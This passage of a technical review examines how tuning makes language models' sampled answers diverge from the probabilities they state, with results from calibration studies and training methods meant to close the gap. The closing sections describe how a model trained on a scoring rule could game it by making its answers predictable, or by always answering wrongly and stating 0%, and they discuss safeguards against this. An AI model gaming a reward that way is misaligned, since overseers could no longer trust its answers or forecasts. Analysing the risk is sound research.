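For Llama 3.1 8B, Jang and colleagues also asked both versions to write lists of 20 answers in the target's proportions. The table gives the average distance from the same five targets.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Single draws | Lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Tuned | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The base model could already describe the targets fairly well, so this ability doesn't come from tuning.

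The published figures give the distances of the lists and the draws from the target, which limit how far the lists could be from the draws. The distance between two distributions can't be greater than the sum of their distances from a third, or smaller than the difference between those distances. Averaged over the targets, these limits show that the base model's lists and draws differed by at most 0.27, and the tuned model's by at least 0.29. For this pair, tuning widened the gap because the draws changed.

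A list is an imperfect substitute for written percentages. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) had eight tuned models write long lists of numbers from a stated distribution and read the token probabilities at each step. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B usually put more than 90% of its probability on a single number, even when the target was nearly even. Its sequence was therefore nearly fixed, though the overall frequencies came close to the target. Gu and colleagues didn't test base models, so the base Llama's lists might be fixed in the same way, or they might be 20 ordinary draws that come close to the target because the model can see its earlier entries.

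### Choosing a number without a stated target

Ansari found the same change when the prompt contained no percentages to copy. Ansari asked the models for a random whole number between 1 and 30 and calculated the exact probability of each number. In all 15 pairs with usable answers from both versions, the tuned model was further from an even distribution. The median distance rose from 0.20 to 0.74 (the maximum possible is 0.97).

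The increase was smallest for SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and largest for Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966. The base version of Gemma gave 17 a probability of 3%, slightly less than an even share, while the tuned version gave it 99.96%.

Ansari made the prompts as similar as possible. The base models continued a text with two answered examples, and the tuned models' replies already began with "Answer: ", so a number was the natural continuation for both. Ansari excluded two more pairs because one or both versions rarely wrote a bare number. None of Ansari's models has more than 8 billion parameters, and Jang and colleagues' models have 7–8 billion, so the size of the effect in much larger models is uncertain.

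In 12 of the 15 tuned models, the most probable number differed from the base model's, so tuning did more than exaggerate the base models' preferences. For the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the most probable number was 17, at 18%. After tuning, 17 had a probability of 0.04% and 15 had 99.3%.

The tuned models' avoidance of multiples of 10 was also new. Base models gave these numbers, except those at the ends of the range, about as often as an even distribution would. They gave the lowest and highest numbers less often than the others, about a third as often in the range up to 30, and tuned models almost never gave them. One possible source of these patterns is people's habits when picking a "random" number, which the models could have learned from their training examples. Ansari couldn't test this because none of the models' training examples are public.

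*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) had already found that tuning lowers entropy. The study used short texts in which the numbers imply the probabilities. One describes a bag with 17 red and 99 blue marbles and stops just before the colour of the marble that someone draws. Across eight pairs of open base and tuned models, the tuned versions' entropy was lower by an average of 0.50 bits for marbles, 0.36 bits for other word problems and 1.19 bits for draws from a range of numbers. The tuned models had about half the entropy that the numbers in the texts imply. However, the base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, so their entropy figures are less reliable.

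### How rewards sharpen a distribution

Reward training weighs each answer's score against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For one prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the starting model's probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ the reward for that answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

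The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best distribution.

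According to this formula, training multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their rewards. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148, which changes probabilities of 50% each to 99.3% and 0.7%. A small preference among raters can therefore make the model give the same answer almost every time, even with the penalty.

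Answers with equal rewards keep their original odds, though. If raters liked "heads" and "tails" equally, the optimum would leave the model's coin flips unchanged. Sharpening between equally good answers therefore needs a further explanation.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer familiar text, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias. They use the base model's probabilities as a measure of familiarity, since the base model learned them from a very large body of text, and write the reward as

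$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which doesn't affect the result because it is the same for every answer to a prompt.) With this reward, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

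The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so training raises their base probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, which is greater than 1 whenever the bias is positive. With a power of 5, base probabilities of 70% and 30% become proportional to $0.7^5 = 0.168$ and $0.3^5 = 0.0024$, which rescale to about 98.6% and 1.4%. Sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.2 has the same effect. With the same power, a 55/45 split becomes about 73/27, and an even split stays even.

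Jiayi Zhang and colleagues checked for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of replies with human ratings. Among 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct, the reply with the higher base-model probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. At 0.57, a power of 5 would require a $\beta$ of about 0.14. That figure is only a rough guide, because they fitted $\alpha$ to the log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, and the two are the same only for one-token answers.

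The argument also suggests why stated percentages could stay accurate after tuning. A request for a distribution is a different prompt, and its most likely reply can be an accurate description. When Jiayi Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, the average of its replies was close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. When asked directly to name a state, Claude kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. If a tuned model stated exactly the base distribution but sampled from its fifth power, the sharpening exponent between the stated and sampled distributions would be 5. However, RedPajama is only a substitute for Claude's base model, so this part of the argument remains untested.

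Raising the base model's probabilities to a power can't fully explain Ansari's results. A power greater than 1 keeps the probabilities in the same order, so every tuned model should have had the same most likely number as its base model, but not all did. Some of the base distributions were so close to even that a small difference between the prompts could have changed which number was most likely. That is much less plausible for Qwen3-1.7B, where 17 had more than five times its even share before tuning and almost disappeared afterwards. Training must also have favoured particular numbers, either through the rewards or the example replies.

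### Sharpening from supervised training alone

Typicality bias acts through preferences between replies, but models sharpen before any preference training. Mistral's developers say they tuned Mistral 7B v0.3 with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning from human ratings, yet the tuned model missed the five targets by 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the base model. DPO, the only stage of OLMo-2's training that uses preferences, accounts for 0.090 of the total rise of 0.206.

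In their own tests, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B and the Tülu 3 models tuned from it continue poems, and measured how much continuations of the same poem differed in meaning. On a scale where 100% is the most diverse, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after preference training with DPO, so most of the loss came before preference training.

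None of these studies tested why imitation has this effect. In theory, a model that imitates varied replies should learn to vary as much as they do. But a training set usually has one reply for each prompt, so it contains little direct information about how replies to the same prompt would differ. If the replies also have a narrow style, or if training repeats them often enough for the model to memorize them, its probabilities will concentrate on fewer answers. Most prompts in such sets also have better and worse answers, so a model may learn to put most of its probability on one answer even when the prompt asks for a random draw.

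In a pipeline like OLMo-2's, the later stages start from the supervised model, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula is already sharper than the base model. Any exponent from typicality bias then applies to this sharper distribution.

### Asking a base model for percentages

A base model continues documents, so it may follow a request for percentages with another question or a paragraph about statistics. Even if it writes a number, it is unclear whose answers the number describes. After the words "How often would you answer Vienna?", a likely continuation is a reply from the person being asked, perhaps a tourist in an interview. The percentage might be a good guess about that person but unrelated to the model's own probabilities.

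Researchers try to get around the first problem by writing a text in which a number would naturally come next, often after a few completed examples. This doesn't always work. With Ansari's two examples, the base OLMo-2 7B wrote a bare number in 99.5% of cases, but the base Mistral 7B did so in only 2.7%.

The confidence a base model states can also depend partly on the examples the researcher puts in the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had base models rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after two completed examples. When both examples contained the same rating, the models' own ratings tended to bunch together, and very high ratings in the examples raised the models' ratings.

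### Stated confidence before and after tuning

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made all four measurements for six pairs of models on four-option MMLU questions. They read each option's probability directly, and separately asked the models for a percentage for each option in turn. The table gives the calibration errors, where 0 is perfect.

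| Model | Option probabilities, base | Option probabilities, tuned | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

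Both kinds of probability became less accurate in every pair. The base models' option probabilities were good, which fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that the sampled answers of base models with fewer than a billion parameters were already well calibrated. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) is a partial exception. It found that, on multiple-choice prompts about people's incomes, base models were underconfident and tuned models were overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that tuned models are overconfident whichever instructions their developers train them on.

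The table also shows that the gap exists before tuning. The base Qwen3 4B's option probabilities had an error of 0.04 and its stated percentages had an error of 0.45, so the two must differ. These errors don't give the size of the gap, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each measurement with the correct answers, not with the other measurement.

They also measured the effects of tuning and the chat format separately. Averaged over the six pairs, the error of the stated percentages was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 for the tuned models with the same plain text, and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. Tuning therefore caused most of the increase. The chat format may add to the error because it presents the answer as the model's own. Tuned models stated percentages that were on average 18 points higher for an answer in their own turn than for the same answer in the user's message.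 Plain text has no such turns, so comparing a base model with a chat model changes both the tuning and whether the answer is presented as the model's own.

Hefan Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. They compared each model's stated confidence in its chosen answer with the probability it assigned to that answer among the options.

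| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between stated confidence and answer probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Correlation between them | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The gap was only slightly larger in tuned models than in base models, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.044). Tuned models often gave their chosen answer a probability close to 1, but they also stated higher confidence, so the gap stayed nearly the same size. In the experiments with target distributions, the stated probabilities stayed close to the target while the sampled answers became more concentrated, so the gap grew.

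The correlations between models' ratings and their answer probabilities are low for both kinds of model. Song and colleagues also found weak agreement between replies and probabilities in a mixture of base and tuned models. In Hefan Zhang and colleagues' tests, larger base models had higher correlations, apparently because their ratings varied more, whereas many smaller ones kept repeating an 8 or a 10. Among tuned models, the correlation stayed flat or fell with size because nearly all the answer probabilities were close to 1, which left little variation for the ratings to match.

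These ratings cover only the answer the model chose. A model that answers Vienna 60% of the time and states a confidence of 60% would have a distance of zero, whether its other answers were all Prague or split evenly between Prague and Lisbon. A comparison of whole distributions, with percentages for every answer from both a base model and its tuned version, is still missing.

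## Can the gap be closed?

In the city example, the model states 55% for Vienna but names it in 82% of calls. Training could teach the model to state 82% or to name Vienna less often. If the prompt asked the model to forecast its own answers, the forecast should move towards 82%. If the prompt set a target for how often to name Vienna, the model's answers should move towards that target. If the 55% was verbalized confidence, perhaps neither should change.

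### Training a model to state its own agreement

Models can summarize their answers fairly well after seeing 20 of them, but that takes 20 extra calls per question. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) trained models to convey similar information in a single call.

Researchers had a language model answer each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it and converted that share into a hedge, such as "possible" for 40–55% or "very likely" for 80–90%. A second model worked the hedge into the answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the results. The method requires no answer key. The training set keeps all ten answers to each question, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would give each answer as often as before, but with a hedge.

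Training raised OLMo2 13B's binned faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.78, while a prompt that asked for hedges raised it only to 0.58. The trained model scored about as well on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on (0.76 and 0.77). A version that predicted a number instead of writing a hedge reached 0.81 on PopQA, but the number came from an extra component attached to the network, not from the model's text.

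The trained model scored 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 for calling every answer 50% likely, but it used the whole range of hedges. If it had assigned the same mix of hedges at random, it would have scored only about 0.63, assuming its answers covered all ten levels of agreement. The hedges therefore contain information about agreement. Where training made the score worse, the model mostly sounded too doubtful about answers it gave consistently.

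The wording can also mislead. The trained model attached "impossible" to about a third of its PopQA answers, because the training data used that word for answers that almost none of the other samples supported. A reader would take "it is impossible that she directed the film" as a claim about the film, but it only means that the model would rarely name her if asked again.

### A failed test and a later rescue

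*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* is a preregistered study of a related method on Gemma 3 4B. The study sampled ten answers from the model to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by the number that were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. It then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence.

These targets require an answer key because they depend on whether the model's answers are correct, not on how often they agree. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, its agreement is 100% but its target is 5%. The method therefore trains verbalized confidence rather than self-prediction.

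The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on errors. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target probability near 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and under the registered rules the project should have stopped there.

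The study then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control run with the same answers but shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not just from practice at writing percentages. This second result is exploratory because the study removed the filter after the first result was known. It also covers only one model and one training run.

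The rescued model almost always gave a probability of 5% or 95%. In the training data, 85% of the questions had either ten correct answers or none, which left few examples in between. On new questions, the model was right on 77% of the answers it rated at 95% and 22% of those it rated at 5%. Its probabilities were useful for sorting answers but much too extreme.

Both versions also lost accuracy on trivia, by 7.6 percentage points with the filter and 7.5 without it. Training on wrong answers probably wasn't the main cause, since the filter removed them all.

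### A score that rewards accurate forecasts

Instead of imitating prepared examples, a model could train on a score for its forecasts. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models involve relations between replies, which ordinary training can't detect because it scores each reply alone. They propose maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]$$

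where $y_i$ is the model's reply to prompt $x_i$ and $\phi$ scores how consistent the replies are with one another. For confidence, one reply is a stated probability $q$ that the model will answer a question correctly, and the others are $N$ sampled answers to that question:

$$\phi = \mathrm{score}\Big(q,\ \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, so computing it requires an answer key. For self-prediction, $a_i$ could instead be 1 whenever answer $i$ is Vienna, without needing a key.

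The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Squared error has this property. If the model answers Vienna with probability $r$, the expected penalty for stating $q$, scored against a single answer $a$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-a)^2\big] = (q-r)^2 + r(1-r)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the penalty is lowest when $q = r$. When $r$ is 0.82, the penalty is 0.148 for a forecast of 82%, 0.180 for 100% and 0.221 for 55%. Averaging $N$ answers before scoring divides the second term by $N$ but doesn't change the best forecast.

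Absolute error isn't proper, though it looks equally reasonable. Its expected value is $r(1-q) + (1-r)q$, which for this example is $0.82 - 0.64q$. The penalty is lowest at a forecast of 100%, so training on it would make the model's stated probabilities too extreme.

### Training the answers to match a target

Arabi and colleagues changed how often a model gives each answer. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to draw from distributions described in the prompt. GRPO draws a group of replies to each prompt, 64 in this study, and gives each reply a reward. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely.

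GRPO usually rewards correct answers, but a single random draw can't be correct or incorrect. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, so if every reply gets the same score for how far the whole group is from the target, the result is zero and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues also tried splitting 256 replies into four groups and comparing the groups' scores, but the median error on most of the training targets ended where it had started.

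Their solution compares each reply with the rest of its group. If reply $i$ gives outcome $x_i$, its reward is

$$A_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of that outcome and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other replies. Outcomes that the group produces too rarely get a positive reward, and those it produces too often get a negative one.

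Suppose the target is 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C, and six replies give A three times, B once, C once and one invalid answer. For each A, two of the other five replies are also A, so the reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.4), or 0.2. B gets 0.6, C gets 0.4 and the invalid reply gets 0. Subtracting the average of 0.27 leaves B and C positive, A slightly negative and the invalid reply clearly negative.

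The objective behind this reward is the squared distance between the model's distribution $\pi$ and the target:

$$D = \sum_x \big(\pi(x) - q(x)\big)^2$$

On average, the share of the other replies that give $x$ equals $\pi(x)$. Before GRPO subtracts the group average, the expected training step is therefore

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\cdot 2\big(q(x)-\pi(x)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(x) = -\nabla D$$

because $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$. The model moves in the direction that reduces $D$ fastest. Subtracting the average adds a small push towards fewer outcomes. With groups of 64, this moves the optimum by a total variation distance of at most 0.016, but with groups of two, the optimum would be to always give the target's most likely outcome.

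The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. Arabi and colleagues also tried a version that used only the reward's sign, which worked about as well on most targets but failed on those with many rare outcomes, where the median distance ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10. In a group of 64, an outcome with a target probability of 0.001 is treated as too rare if it appears once and too common if it appears twice, so the sign of its reward doesn't depend on its exact target.

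### How far the training carries over

The model was trained on 80 target distributions from five families, including biased coins. For the coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, training reduced the model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, still about eight times the target. The median excess distance fell from 0.477 to 0.101 across the training targets, excluding one family with many rare outcomes, and from 0.483 to 0.161 for new parameters in the same families.

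The table gives results for 100 targets from five new families, along with scores on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

| Method | Median excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Group-based reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

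Supervised training fitted the five original families even better than the group-based reward did, but it damaged the model's other abilities. Some of that damage may have come from its higher learning rate and the lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The improvement on new families was uneven. The distance fell from 0.606 to 0.139 for the logarithmic series, which has a steadily decreasing shape like one of the training families, but barely changed for a distribution of empty boxes (0.615 to 0.623). A model trained on a single target reached 0.397 overall, better than the 0.447 reached by a model trained on 80 targets with the same prompt format. However, the single-target model had mostly learned one shape. It ignored the parameter in the prompt and got worse on two of the five families, while the 80-target model improved on all five. A lower overall distance is therefore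 weak evidence that a model has learned to sample from the distribution described in a prompt.

Training carried over better on tasks with at most six options. Arabi and colleagues trained the same small model on draws from urns and on opinion surveys from different countries, with the probabilities stated in the prompt. The median excess distance fell from 0.33 to 0.04 on new urns and from 0.26 to 0.03 on new survey questions. On a task about book preferences that was absent from training, it fell from 0.48 to 0.15. When the urn and survey prompts omitted the probabilities and the model had to work them out, the distance fell from 0.31 to 0.11. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points.

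All these results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and they concern target distributions. Arabi and colleagues didn't train a model to follow percentages it had stated about its own answers.

Rewarding varied valid answers without using the target didn't work. It raised the median excess distance on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663. Some targets, such as the coin that almost never lands on heads, need less variety than the model already has.

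### Letting the model accept or reject a draw

Verbalized rejection sampling leaves the model's weights alone. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted it from a standard statistical technique. Suppose the target is a coin with a 30% chance of heads:

1. Ordinary software flips a fair coin.
2. The prompt describes the target coin, the fair coin and the result of the flip, and asks the model to accept or reject that result.
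3. If the model accepts, the result counts as the draw. If it rejects, the software flips again.

For this to give 30% heads, the model must accept each result $x$ with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}, \qquad M = \max_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P$ is the target and $Q$ is the fair coin. Here $M$ is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should accept every tails and 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 43%, of heads. Out of 100 flips, it would keep 50 tails and about 21 heads, and 21 out of 71 is 30%.

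The model still has to decide randomly about heads, which models do badly. But its decision about tails requires no randomness, and the fair coin supplies some of the variation. Even a model that always made the more likely decision would produce no heads for targets below one third, 50% heads for targets between one third and two thirds, and only heads above that. Its error would average about 14 percentage points across all targets, compared with 25 for a model that always names the more likely side.

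Xiao and colleagues tested 101 probabilities from 0% to 100%, drawing 100 samples for each. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average error fell from 19.6 points with direct requests to 6.0 with rejection sampling. Even a perfect sampler would miss by about 3 points on average. The error also fell for GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B.

Part of the gain came from the prompt. When the researchers always proposed the same result and asked only for the decision to accept or reject, Llama's error was 11.7 points, still lower than with direct requests. The reason is unclear. The model often left $M$ out of its written reasoning and so calculated the wrong probability, but telling it to include $M$ raised the error to 18.3 points. With the full method, the same instruction raised the error only from 6.0 to 7.3 points, which supports the researchers' view that most of the benefit comes from the procedure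 itself.

The practical case for the method is weaker, because a program that can flip a fair coin can usually flip a biased one too, and models given an external random number already draw accurately. Xiao and colleagues see it as useful where a model can't call tools, and perhaps later for distributions that people can describe only in words. The method also helped less when there were more outcomes, reducing the error by about a third for the number of heads in five flips.

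### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, from Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, instead of one joke. Software can then pick one at random according to those probabilities.

When asked for one joke, a tuned model tends to give the same familiar joke each time. When asked for probabilities, it describes a distribution, which can still be close to what it learned in pretraining, as with Claude's US states. The method therefore works around the narrowing of the model's answers but does not reverse it.

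The method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Users can also ask for replies that are each below a chosen probability, and lower limits gave more diverse replies. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but quality fell when they requested too many replies at once.

Greater diversity doesn't show that the stated probabilities are right. When Arabi and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, many lists were unusable, and the usable ones had a median distance of 0.71 from the target. Pooling ten lists per target gave an excess distance of 0.518, only slightly better than the untrained model's 0.589. Arabi and colleagues note that Jiayi Zhang and colleagues tested much larger models, so this failure may be limited to small ones.

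Verbalized Sampling also doesn't close the original gap. It replaces the model's ordinary answers with draws from the distribution the model states, so the answers match that distribution by construction. If a user goes back to asking for one joke, the model will give the familiar joke again.

### Comparing the costs

| Method | Preparation | Calls in use | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 20 answers, then summarize | None | 21 per summary | None, since the weights don't change |
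| Train hedges on agreement | About 15 hours to build two versions of the data, 2.5 hours to train | 1 per answer | 0.4 to 3.6 points on factual questions |
| Train confidence on correct answers (Gemma 3 4B) | 20,000 sampled answers and an answer key | 1 per answer | 7.5 points on trivia |
| Group-based reward | 1 to 3 hours on one graphics processor | 1 per draw | 0.1 to 2.1 points on MMLU |
| Verbalized rejection sampling | None | Up to 2 per draw on average | None, since the weights don't change |
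| Verbalized Sampling | None | 1 for about 5 candidates | None found |

The accuracy figures come from different models and tests, so they can be compared only roughly. The training times are for models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and would be much longer for a leading commercial model.

Training makes sense when a model will answer many questions. Eikema and colleagues sampled about 56,500 answers to build their training set. Drawing ten answers per question to measure agreement would require the same number of samples after 5,654 questions. For a few important questions, sampling takes less computation and measures the current model directly. Users of closed models often have to sample because they can't change the weights.

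### When training also changes the answers

The same weights produce the forecasts and the answers, so training on one can change the other. This happened when researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a record of its own behavior.

Eikema and colleagues checked whether training had changed the model's answers by drawing 20 answers per question before and after training and comparing the two distributions. They differed only slightly more than two sets of answers from the untrained model did. In the Gemma study, accuracy dropped, so the answers did change, and the better AUROC may partly reflect answers that were easier to rate. The study suggests training the model to repeat its original answer word for word and add only the confidence, which would help separate improvements in the confidence ratings from changes in the answers.

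If the training score can affect the answers as well as the forecast, a worse problem arises. For a forecast $q$ over several possible answers, the expected squared-error penalty is

$$\sum_x \big(q(x)-\pi(x)\big)^2 + 1 - \sum_x \pi(x)^2$$

The first part is zero for any perfect forecast. The rest depends only on the answers, and it is zero only when the model always gives the same answer. A model that answers 82% Vienna, 14% Prague and 4% Lisbon, and states exactly those probabilities, has a penalty of 0.31. If it always answered Vienna and stated 100%, its penalty would be zero. So a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts when behavior is fixed, also rewards a model for making its answers more predictable.

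Measuring the gap directly doesn't solve this, because the total variation distance is zero in both cases. With an answer key, the model could get a perfect score by always being right, or by always being wrong and stating 0%.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that training for consistency alone can lead to useless solutions. They suggest combining it with ordinary training for helpful answers, or adding a penalty for drifting from the original model. Another safeguard is to sample the answers from a frozen copy of the model and train only the forecasts to match them. Changing the answers then can't improve the score, though the answers may still change because the model uses the same weights for both tasks.

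The group-based reward of Arabi and colleagues avoids the trivial solution because the prompt fixes the target. The reward would penalize a model that always answered Vienna whenever the target included Prague. If the target were instead the model's own stated distribution, and training could change that distribution, the model could again state 100% for Vienna and never answer anything else.
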